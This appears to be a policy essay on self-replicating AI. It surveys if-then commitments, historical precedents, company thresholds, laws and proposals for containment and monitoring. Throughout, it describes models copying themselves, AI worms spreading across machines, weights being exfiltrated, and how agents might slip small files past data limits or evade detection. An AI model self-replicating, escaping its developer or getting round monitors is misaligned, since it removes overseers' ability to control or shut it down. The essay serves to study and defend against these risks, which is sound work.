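An if-then commitment postpones expensive measures until a model reaches a chosen level of ability. The Carnegie Endowment defines it as a developer's promise to have certain protections in place if an AI model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if the protections aren't ready. The capability that triggers the promise is called a tripwire. In the main example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to keep users from getting that help and terrorists from stealing the weights.

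A version for self-replication might require a developer to keep a model's weights private and guard them against theft if the model can complete an end-to-end test against monitored and reasonably secure machines.

People who disagree about when the capability will arrive can still agree to require protections when it does. Someone who expects it next year expects the protections next year, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for little more than testing. Bengio and colleagues supported the idea in *Science* for this reason. They wanted requirements that tighten automatically if AI advances quickly and relax if it slows, with company commitments in place until governments finish their rules.

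The tripwire has to be well below the dangerous level of ability. If the ability doubles every four months and a safeguard takes a year to build, the ability will double three times in that year, so the tripwire has to be at one eighth of the dangerous level. The Carnegie Endowment recommends such a buffer, which also helps because tests are usually easier than the real task. For replication, scores on the weakest step would probably make a better tripwire than end-to-end success, which can jump too suddenly to leave a buffer.

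If-then commitments also work only if companies keep them. Voluntary promises are unlikely to hold companies back for long when a lot of money is at stake, and the Carnegie Endowment expects that regulation and probably international coordination will be necessary. It also accepts escape clauses, which let a company stop complying if a less careful competitor is about to overtake it. This protects responsible companies from falling behind, but it also lets them drop safeguards during a race, when safeguards matter most.

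*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a sharper criticism. It considers tripwires someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI that deceives people or pretends to share their goals, and concludes that models have since crossed or nearly crossed all of them while companies carried on. No company had committed to those tripwires, so none broke a promise, and people may have learned since 2020 that some of these behaviours are less dangerous than they sound. But a company with a valuable new model would have a strong incentive to explain away a real tripwire in the same way, and could easily do so.

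If-then commitments are least suited to worms. Someone who launches a worm has made no commitment to anyone and can use a model that is already public. If a new harness gives an old public model the capability, its developer can no longer take the most useful precaution, which is keeping the weights private. If-then commitments fit closed models much better, because their developers can still decide where the weights go.

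### Recombinant DNA

Biologists faced a similar decision in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to insert DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. Bacteria copy themselves, so an accident might have been impossible to reverse.

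The pause lasted only months. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

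The US National Institutes of Health began to relax its rules on recombinant DNA research at the end of 1978, as experiments suggested that the laboratory bacteria posed little danger, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most of the work. Nobody ever recorded the epidemic that people had feared. The precautions did hinder some research, and in 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to travel to a high-security laboratory in England.

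This history is good evidence that early rules need not be permanent. The rules loosened within a few years as the evidence improved, although Winter and Bullock warn that regulation is often hard to undo. That was probably in part because a funding agency, rather than Congress, had issued them. The history is much weaker evidence that the precautions prevented a disaster, since the danger seems to have been small from the start. Control was also easier than it would be for AI. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, and many of them depended on the same source of money, whereas anyone with a suitable computer can download an open-weight model.

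### Gray goo

The closest precedent for a false alarm about self-replication comes from nanotechnology. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined molecular machines that could build copies of themselves. If each copy takes 1,000 seconds, the number of machines doubles 36 times in ten hours, and one machine becomes more than 68 billion. Within two days the machines would outweigh the Earth if they didn't run out of chemicals long before then. Drexler called the possible result "gray goo".

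The idea reached a wide audience, especially after the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote about it in *Wired* in 2000. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society judged self-replicating machines too distant to concern regulators. The same year, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing didn't need machines that could replicate out of control, since fixed factories would be simpler and more efficient. Drexler said, "I wish I had never used the term 'gray goo'", because the fears it stirred up had hindered research on harmless nanotechnology.

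Drexler's doubling arithmetic was correct, but nobody had built the first machine to start the doubling, and nobody has since. The Royal Society's decision to wait looks right in hindsight, because there was no working prototype and a long series of visible engineering advances would have had to come first. Arguments that go straight from exponential growth to a self-replicating superintelligence have the same gap, since nobody has built the first one. But AI worms have been built, and they have spread across real machines in laboratories.

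Drexler's solution doesn't transfer well to AI either. Factory designers can leave out self-replication because it isn't useful to them, but AI developers can't easily leave out the skills an agent needs to copy a model, since they want it to have most of those skills for other work. They have more control over which agents can access model weights and spare machines.

### Mirror bacteria

Biologists recently tried to prevent a self-replicating danger about a decade or more before anyone could create it. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria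 in check. They recommended that nobody create one without strong evidence that it would be safe.

One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up the project. Scientists, funders and policy experts met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss what limits to set on the research, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Researchers still disagree about how far restrictions should go. Individual mirror molecules can't reproduce and may make long-lasting drugs, so chemists have good reason to protect research on them.

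The warning is evidence that experts can agree to avoid a capability before an accident forces them to. It is not yet clear whether the agreement will hold, because nobody is able to break it yet. The experts also had unusually little to give up, since no company sells mirror bacteria and scientists can do most of the useful research without making a whole organism.

With AI, the work that would have to stop is much harder to separate from the work people want. The nearest equivalent is probably a ban on releasing a self-copying agent onto the open internet, even as an experiment. Researchers would lose little, since they can learn a great deal on isolated networks, but the ban would not stop an attacker.

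## Red lines, company thresholds and laws

Researchers were writing rules about self-replicating AI years before any model could copy itself. Companies later set thresholds for their own models, and governments passed laws. The documents that come closest to banning replication are not binding.

### Declarations

In January 2017 AI researchers drew up 23 principles at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA four decades earlier. One of these Asilomar AI Principles covers systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. Such systems "must be subject to strict safety and control measures", though the principles don't specify any. California's legislature endorsed the list in 2018 in a non-binding resolution.

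The word "designed" excludes much of what now looks dangerous. Alibaba trained Qwen as a general-purpose model, and it turned out to have the skills needed for replication. The principle would apply to a worm built around Qwen, but probably not to Qwen itself.

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) agreed that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human ...". The other red lines in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* concern power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the statement, including the pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

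The Beijing red line prohibits an ability, so a model can cross it without ever misbehaving. A model that can copy itself unaided when told to could also do so without approval. Read literally, the red line therefore rules out the Qwen models that copied themselves in the tests by Air and colleagues, but nobody withdrew those models. The literal reading may be too broad to enforce, because any agent good enough to administer servers can probably copy a model between them. A ban on replication outside an authorised environment would be easier to reconcile with useful work.

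The Global Call for AI Red Lines was launched at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. Its *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) asks governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. The call doesn't specify the limits, according to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*, but *A 'global call for AI red lines' sounds the alarm*, a news report on the launch, includes self-replication among its examples. Governments had reached no such agreement by early December 2026.

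More than 200 people signed at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reports that some signatories worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed as individuals, so their employers took on no obligation, and none of the three declarations is binding.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Companies have made more specific promises about their own models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers agreed to set risk thresholds. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they also agreed not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce. The commitment was voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. At the time, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a threshold for replication, which all three later removed.

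Anthropic (2023) set the earliest company threshold in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined a series of AI Safety Levels modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. A model could reach the third level, ASL-3, by making catastrophic misuse substantially more likely or by showing "autonomous replication in the lab". It met the replication condition if it had a 50% overall success rate on a list of relevant tasks, with nobody trying to stop it. Anthropic would then have to protect the model's weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them and states could do so only at significant expense. If the protections weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training.

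Anthropic deliberately set this threshold well below the dangerous level. It thought an ASL-3 model probably couldn't survive in the real world, or get past even simple security around its own weights, but it was concerned that somebody might steal the model and improve it. A model's refusals didn't count in its favour, because a thief could remove them with a little training.

*Responsible Scaling*, from the Washington policy institute IAPS, describes how Anthropic applied the rule to Claude 3 in 2024. The model would cross the boundary if it passed at least half of the tasks, and one success in ten attempts was enough to pass a task. IAPS objected that such a boundary is hard to translate into a level of risk to society. The boundary is far short of a working replicator, since a model could pass a task it usually fails (as with RepliBench's pass@10), but a low bar is reasonable for an early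 tripwire.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint". Under version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a model reached the checkpoint if it could do a wide range of advanced software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic saw this ability as a step toward models that earn money and run copies of themselves in operations that are hard to shut down. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more tests and faster preparation, but would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards.

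Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that these abilities, at the level it had first chosen, didn't require ASL-3 protection. A critic on the forum LessWrong complained in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that the company had neither explained the change nor committed to any particular action. The complaint is a little unfair, because Anthropic did give a reason and said it aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached the checkpoint. But it published no evidence for its reason and did not make that security a requirement.

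The change probably made little difference to protection against theft by outsiders, because in May 2025 Anthropic switched on ASL-3 safeguards for its most capable models anyway, over the risk of chemical and biological weapons. It is less clear how well those safeguards would stop a model from copying itself out. That month Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop, arguing that the threats in question didn't depend on a few employees stealing weights. An AI agent working inside the company is more like an insider than an outside thief, so a threshold for replication might have required a different decision.

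Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Its four thresholds cover help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None mentions replication, and neither do those in version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

Anthropic (2026) gave three general reasons for the rewrite. Preset thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, governments had acted slowly, and no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. It didn't discuss replication separately, and no level of replication ability now triggers a specific safeguard. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview still covers escape from the company, and an escaped model could also fall under the threshold for misaligned AI.

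Anthropic has also weakened its promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises the original commitment, which was to pause if adequate protections weren't ready before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now commits to delay a highly capable model mainly if the company has a clear lead or if all of its relevant competitors have strong safeguards. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. That is a serious argument, but under these conditions the commitment is weakest during a close race with a careless rival.

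### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published a first draft of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, with "model autonomy" as one of the categories. A model would reach the highest level, Critical, if it could profitably survive and replicate in the wild with minimal instruction, or get its own weights out despite the security measures then in use. OpenAI promised not to continue developing a model that remained at Critical with safeguards in place.

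In April 2025 OpenAI split this category up. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and reaching a threshold in any of these triggers required safeguards. "Autonomous replication and adaptation" became a research category, so OpenAI studies the threat and tries to improve the tests. If the risk grows, the listed response is to make replication a tracked category. The change was a demotion for replication, although Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported the research categories as additions.

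OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said the threat models for replication were "not yet sufficiently mature", but did not name the criterion that replication failed. Harm from replication seems hard to remedy. The case for severity is weaker, because OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and copying alone causes neither.

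The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz strongly disliked the change. His *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argued that autonomy was emerging rapidly and that RepliBench, published the same week, showed models getting close to replication. He read more into RepliBench than Black and colleagues did, since they saw no credible threat at the time. His objection to the timing is still a good one, because a threshold exists to prepare for a threat before it becomes credible.

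OpenAI's definition of replication covers only severe harm that a model could cause without using any tracked capability. A model that spreads by hacking would therefore fall under cybersecurity, which does have thresholds. However, a model reaches the lower threshold, High, only if it can attack "reasonably hardened targets" or automate the discovery and use of important software flaws. The targets in the 2026 replication experiments were much easier, so a small model could run a worm on neglected machines without reaching High.

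Google DeepMind made a similar change. Its first *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) included a "critical capability level" for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind called that edition exploratory and expected it to change significantly. The February 2025 edition dropped the level and added others for models whose reasoning might let them evade oversight and undermine human control. The September 2025 edition expanded its coverage of models that interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. An escaped replica would undermine human control, but a worm that does what its human owner wants might not reach the new levels.

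### Did the thresholds loosen as scores rose?

Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies removed or demoted replication, in a period when AISI found that success rates on replication tasks were rising quickly. The timing is consistent with the suspicion that companies will explain away an inconvenient tripwire.

The best reply is that the early thresholds were guesses, and that companies later learned some were too low. This is plausible for Anthropic's threshold. Open-weight models with many of the relevant skills have been public for some time, and nobody has reported a self-sustaining population of them. A company would have little reason to keep expensive safeguards tied to a level of ability that had turned out to be fairly harmless.

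But this reply explains only why the companies dropped their old thresholds, not why they didn't replace them. A company that finds a threshold too low would normally raise it. Anthropic had sketched a higher one in 2023, for a model that could replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. It never made this a working threshold, and OpenAI set no level for its research category.

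The companies could also argue that a closed model would reach their other thresholds first, because it would need strong hacking skills to escape. That is probably true of the largest models. The main drawback so far is that companies no longer have to state publicly how close their models are to replicating, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge when stronger measures are due.

### A tripwire in practice

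If a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI's rules require the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* that some experts thought the models involved in the Hugging Face incident in July 2026 might already have reached that level.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other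 Astra workloads were waiting for more secure systems, while some training and testing continued under new rules.

This is evidence that a company will slow down even somewhat to its own disadvantage. But it is less than the complete halt that the framework seems to require, although being unable to rule out that a model has reached Critical is not quite the same as finding that it has. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026, when a model may have reached that level, OpenAI was still promising a revision. OpenAI has since released models under the Astra name.

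The episode supports Anthropic's complaint that thresholds are ambiguous. It also suggests that an incident can be more persuasive than a test score, which is worrying for replication because the first serious incident may be irreversible.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing replication by law. Its preamble lists models "making copies of themselves" among the possible systemic risks of general-purpose AI. The preamble is not binding by itself, but the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, protect the models against attack and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules.

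The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply. Developers who sign it must consider loss of control as one of four specified systemic risks. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they mostly write themselves. The code's definition of loss of control also appears in *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a developer's safety policy. The definition covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and gives self-replication as one possible cause.

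The code also requires signatories to report serious security breaches within five days, including a model exfiltrating its own weights. This gives developers a clear duty to tell regulators about an escape whether or not the model has hurt anyone, though five days is slow if the model is copying itself quickly.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law doesn't mention replication by name. It does count a model evading the control of its developer or user as a catastrophic risk, but only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

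Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Loss of control, or the theft or escape of weights, counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that copied itself to an outside server might therefore not be reportable in California until somebody was hurt, unless it had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This is a serious gap for replication, because the best time to act is while there are few copies and before anyone is hurt.

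New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 listed the "escape" of model weights among reportable incidents. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the law much closer to California's, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident.

These laws partly turn company promises into legal duties. As Anthropic notes, Europe, California and New York have started to require developers to publish safety frameworks like the ones companies first wrote voluntarily. If a company's framework promises specific safeguards against replication, California can penalise the company for breaking that promise. But companies can amend their frameworks, so when they loosen their thresholds, they also change what the law can enforce. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes evading a developer's controls in its definition of loss of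 control but, unlike the European definition, doesn't name self-replication.

None of the three laws exempts a large model simply because its weights are public. The problem is size. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token of training text. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3. If it used the same amount for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, training took

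6 × (27 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 operations

That is a little over half the European threshold and about one-seventeenth of the American ones. Yet Qwen3.6 is one of the models that copied themselves in the tests by Air and colleagues. Lower thresholds would cover it, along with many harmless models. Even then, a law can only affect future releases.

### Washington's pre-release framework

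The US has no federal law on AI replication or loss of control. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government has in effect imposed one. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

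The government has therefore shown that it can stop an American company's release within days. No other instrument covered here has done that. But in November 2026 the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*), so outsiders can't tell whether the government tests for replication or what result would lead it to object. Thirty days is enough for an end-to-end test, since a single run takes hours, but not enough to build safeguards if the model succeeds in replicating.

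### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company could pass one only after showing it had adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

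This proposal is an if-then commitment for the whole industry, and it addresses the problem that led Anthropic to weaken its own promise. A company gives up much less by waiting if its competitors have to wait too. The proposal depends on all the leading developers joining, someone checking the safeguards, and a measure of ability that everyone accepts.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has n tokens and the model gives the i-th token a probability of p(i), then

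perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(i))

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly as models improve, both of which are useful in a limit.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate and published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), but he doubted that perplexity was a good measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at acting without making it better at predicting text.

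Kaplan's objection is especially strong for replication. Much of the ability of the worm built by Guan and colleagues came from its harness, and a new harness doesn't change a model's perplexity. Small open-weight models would also stay far below any limit meant for superintelligence. The proposal makes most sense for superintelligence itself, where the danger comes from very high general ability, but even there it would be safer to measure what models can do than how well they predict.

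The table compares all of these instruments as they stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Trigger | Duty | Binding? | Reaches open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | AI designed to self-replicate rapidly | Strict safety and control measures, unspecified | No | In principle |
| Beijing statement (2024) | Ability to copy itself without human approval and assistance | Never allow such a system | No | In principle |
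| Global Call (2025) | For governments to decide; replication is an example | Agree on red lines by the end of 2026 | No | Depends on the agreement |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 (2026) | Four thresholds, none for replication | Risk reports and planned safeguards | Voluntary | No |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | High or Critical level in three categories; replication is only a research category | Safeguards before release at High; a halt to development at Critical until safeguards are specified | Voluntary | Only OpenAI's own |
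| Google DeepMind's framework (2025 editions) | Critical capability levels, including undermining human control | Safeguards suited to the level | Voluntary | Only Google's own |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | More than 10^25 training operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control; report incidents | Act yes, code voluntary | Yes, if large enough |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations; most duties also depend on revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | Yes | Yes, if large enough |
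| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar, with reports within 72 hours | From January 2027 | Yes, if large enough |
| US pre-release framework (June 2026) | Most capable models; criteria not public | Give the government access up to 30 days before release | Voluntary on paper | Only before release, if the developer takes part |
| OpenAI's proposal (November 2026) | Agreed limits on ability beyond the human level | Show adequate safeguards before passing each limit | No, only a proposal | Only if their developers join |

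## Proposals for containing and monitoring self-replicating AI

No single safeguard is likely to be enough, but the effects of partial safeguards multiply. In the earlier illustrative outbreak, each copy made about 3.3 new copies before someone removed it. If patches protected 40% of the suitable machines and defenders found copies in half the time, that number would fall to about 0.99 (3.3 × 0.6 × 0.5). The outbreak would then slowly die out, although neither measure alone would have stopped it.

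### Before release

If a developer tests a model's ability to replicate itself before releasing the weights, it can still keep them private. AISI considers early detection essential because the harm from self-replicating AI may be especially hard to reverse. It thinks this harm could range from a minor annoyance, like a bad spam bot, to costly cyberattacks.

Testing is relevant to worms, rogue models and superintelligence, but a test result applies only to the combination of model and harness that was tested. Guan and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test the two together. A developer would also have to repeat the test whenever a much better harness came out, though a bad result would come too late if the weights were already public.

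Protecting the weights of closed models helps stop rogue ones from copying themselves out, and it would be one of the first obstacles for a superintelligence trying to leave its company. It does nothing about worms built on models that anyone can download. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), Anthropic described limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. This works because the weights are so large. At a limit of one megabyte a second, for example, copying out five terabytes would take 58 days, which gives the company plenty of time to notice. But a 27-gigabyte model would take only seven and a half hours, so the protection weakens as developers fit more ability into smaller files.

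Some agents may be able to replicate without copying their model's weights. *Personality self replicators*, an online essay, considers agents built on harnesses such as OpenClaw, where text files of around 50 kilobytes define the agent. Files that small would get past any practical limit on outgoing data. The agent could put them on another machine and connect them to whatever model was available there. If that model ran on a company's servers, the company could stop the copy by closing the account, but a copy using an open-weight model would have no account to close.

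Developers who publish a model's weights can at least try to make it less useful to attackers. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

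The effect on a long attack could be larger than the drop in those scores. If an attack required ten such tasks in a row, and the model's success on each were independent, its chance of finishing would fall from 37% to 12%. For a worm that can retry failed steps, the chance would fall much less. Moonshot made the weights public on 4 November, and by 3 December the model led open-weight models on one independent index, as Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Even after the removal, attackers therefore have access to a model that is much better at hacking than what they had before.

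Removing knowledge is also a weaker defence than removing the ability to reason. Guan and colleagues argue that small models already reason well enough to plan an attack and mostly lack specific technical knowledge. Their harness supplied that knowledge to a small model, and a harness could probably do the same for a filtered one. Filtering also hurts defenders, who need the same knowledge to find and repair flaws. Filtering out the most dangerous material is probably still worthwhile, but as a way to slow attackers down.

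### Where the computing power comes from

A rogue model that rents machines has to become a customer, so cloud companies could ask for proof of identity before renting out powerful GPUs, as banks do before opening an account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. Every model failed the identity check in AISI's 2025 tests, which is the best evidence that this could work against a rogue model. However, a newer image generator or a human accomplice might get a model past the check. Nearly every cloud company would also have to check identities, since the copies could all rent from one that didn't.

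Identity checks are of little use against a worm, because it steals the machines it runs on. Monitoring is more promising. Criminals have long hijacked cloud machines to mine cryptocurrency, so providers already have a reason to look for stolen computing power. Google's *Threat Horizons* (November 2021) reported that 86% of a sample of 50 recently hijacked Google Cloud machines were mining. An unauthorised model would leave some of the same traces, such as a GPU that is busy when its owner isn't using it.

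A cloud provider can measure how hard a GPU is working and how much data a machine sends without reading the customer's files. But it can't tell from these measurements whether the customer approved the program. A model running on a stolen GPU also looks much more like ordinary AI work than cryptocurrency mining does.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments track high-end AI chips. In an emergency, this would help them find the data centres where a large rogue system might be running. They would not know what the chips were doing, though, and a small model needs only one of the millions in use. Tracking therefore seems most useful against a frontier model or a superintelligence that needs many chips at once. It wouldn't help against a worm on TV boxes, which don't contain such chips.

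### On networks and devices

A worm needs a way into every machine it infects, so ordinary computer security is the most direct defence. Guan and colleagues recommend "zero-trust" networks, in which machines check every request for access, even from inside the same company. A worm that took over one computer could then do less with that computer's privileges.

Guan and colleagues also recommend dividing networks. Splitting a 33-machine network like the one in their test into three separate groups of 11 would limit a worm to 11 machines until it found a way into another group. They didn't run their worm on a divided network, so nobody knows how often it would cross between groups. Installing less software on each machine should also help, because every program is a possible way in.

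Guan and colleagues think their worm could start using a newly published flaw within hours, which would leave organisations little time to patch it. They suggest that organisations estimate how long they need to check and install each patch, compare this with how fast a worm would spread, and prioritise the most urgent patches. Checking takes time because a bad patch can break the system. Guan and colleagues want to automate that work, since they expect worms to become faster as hardware and models improve.

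They also propose adapting their own system to find and fix weaknesses. The idea is attractive because the worm found most of the weaknesses in the test network, and an owner with its list could have removed them before it attacked. Defenders would also have an easier job than the worm, since they can give the system a map of the network and all the passwords it needs.

Fixing security flaws is harder to automate than finding them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tried automating it by having an attacking AI and a defending AI take repeated turns on the same system. The 2026 edition of its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that this made the repairs more successful. A company could plausibly run a similar exercise every night on its own servers.

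Nobody is likely to protect a neglected TV box, so for household devices the manufacturer probably matters more than the owner. Since April 2024, the UK has banned universal default passwords on new connected devices, which closes the route that the Mirai malware used to spread. But the ban doesn't fix devices people already own, and off-brand boxes can remain in use for years without an update. A worm that depended on such devices would have fewer targets each year, though the number may not fall soon enough.

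### What defenders could watch for

A replicating agent produces signs that defenders can look for without knowing the worm's code in advance. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU use, newly started programs for running models, and network scanning. These signs are important because the agents in the tests moved the weights in several ways and set up each copy differently, so security software that only recognises files from earlier infections could easily miss the next copy.

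These signs are hard to tell apart from ordinary AI work. Suppose a company has 10,000 GPU servers, 10 of which are infected, and its detector flags 90% of the infected servers and 1% of the healthy ones (all invented figures). The company gets about 109 alarms, and only 9 of them are real. If that happened every day, the staff might well stop checking.

Combining signs should reduce false alarms. Many servers download a model, and some legitimately scan the network, but one that does both within an hour deserves attention. Waiting for a person to investigate may be too slow when a replication takes less than an hour, so the detector would have to disconnect a suspicious machine automatically. Each false alarm would then interrupt somebody's work, which would give companies a reason to make their detectors less sensitive.

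Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared the environments used in self-replication tests to "soft jelly". He thinks the outcome might look far less scary in a real company with even a medium level of monitoring.

He is probably right about the agents in these experiments. Guan and colleagues deliberately built a worm that didn't encrypt its messages, disguise its code or remove traces of what it had done, and it behaved consistently enough that monitoring software could learn to recognise it. But they warn that an attacker could have the same model plan how to avoid detection. Nobody has measured how well monitoring would work against a worm that tries to hide, and this is one of the most important gaps in the research. Researchers may be reluctant to build such a worm.

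### Taking down copies that have escaped

No organisation clearly has the job of coordinating a worldwide takedown of AI copies. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments and companies don't share a definition of loss of control. Somani and colleagues recommend agreeing on a definition, setting up escalation procedures and practising them, and protecting employees who report problems. They consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient, particularly if an AI has gained control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

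Efforts to contain self-replicating AI could build on some experience with malware. In August 2023 the FBI and European agencies took over the servers that controlled Qakbot, a network of about 700,000 infected computers, and used them to send out a program that removed the malware. Police can therefore clean up other people's computers on a large scale and across borders when the law allows it.

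The operation against Qakbot worked because infected machines received commands from its servers, but an AI worm may have no such servers to take over. Investigators would have to find the infected machines and persuade their owners, their internet providers or a court to act. They could probably save time by starting with machines that have GPUs, because copies that consist only of a harness need a model running elsewhere to plan an attack.

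Vermeer's RAND study considers an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and specialised AI as last resorts against a rogue AI that threatens the survival of the government or of humanity. He chose them because they could have global reach and the United States might be able to use them alone at short notice, so he left out local steps such as cutting power to a data centre.

A nuclear explosion in space creates an electromagnetic pulse that produces high voltages in wires on the ground. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a single centimetre of wire can pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy small components. Vermeer doubts that this would reliably stop an AI. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to about a tenth of its strength, and large computing facilities may have similar protection.

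The pulse from each explosion is also strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. The pulses might also destroy the power grids that people need, while the AI survived on shielded machines or was restored from backups. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option, and that seems right.

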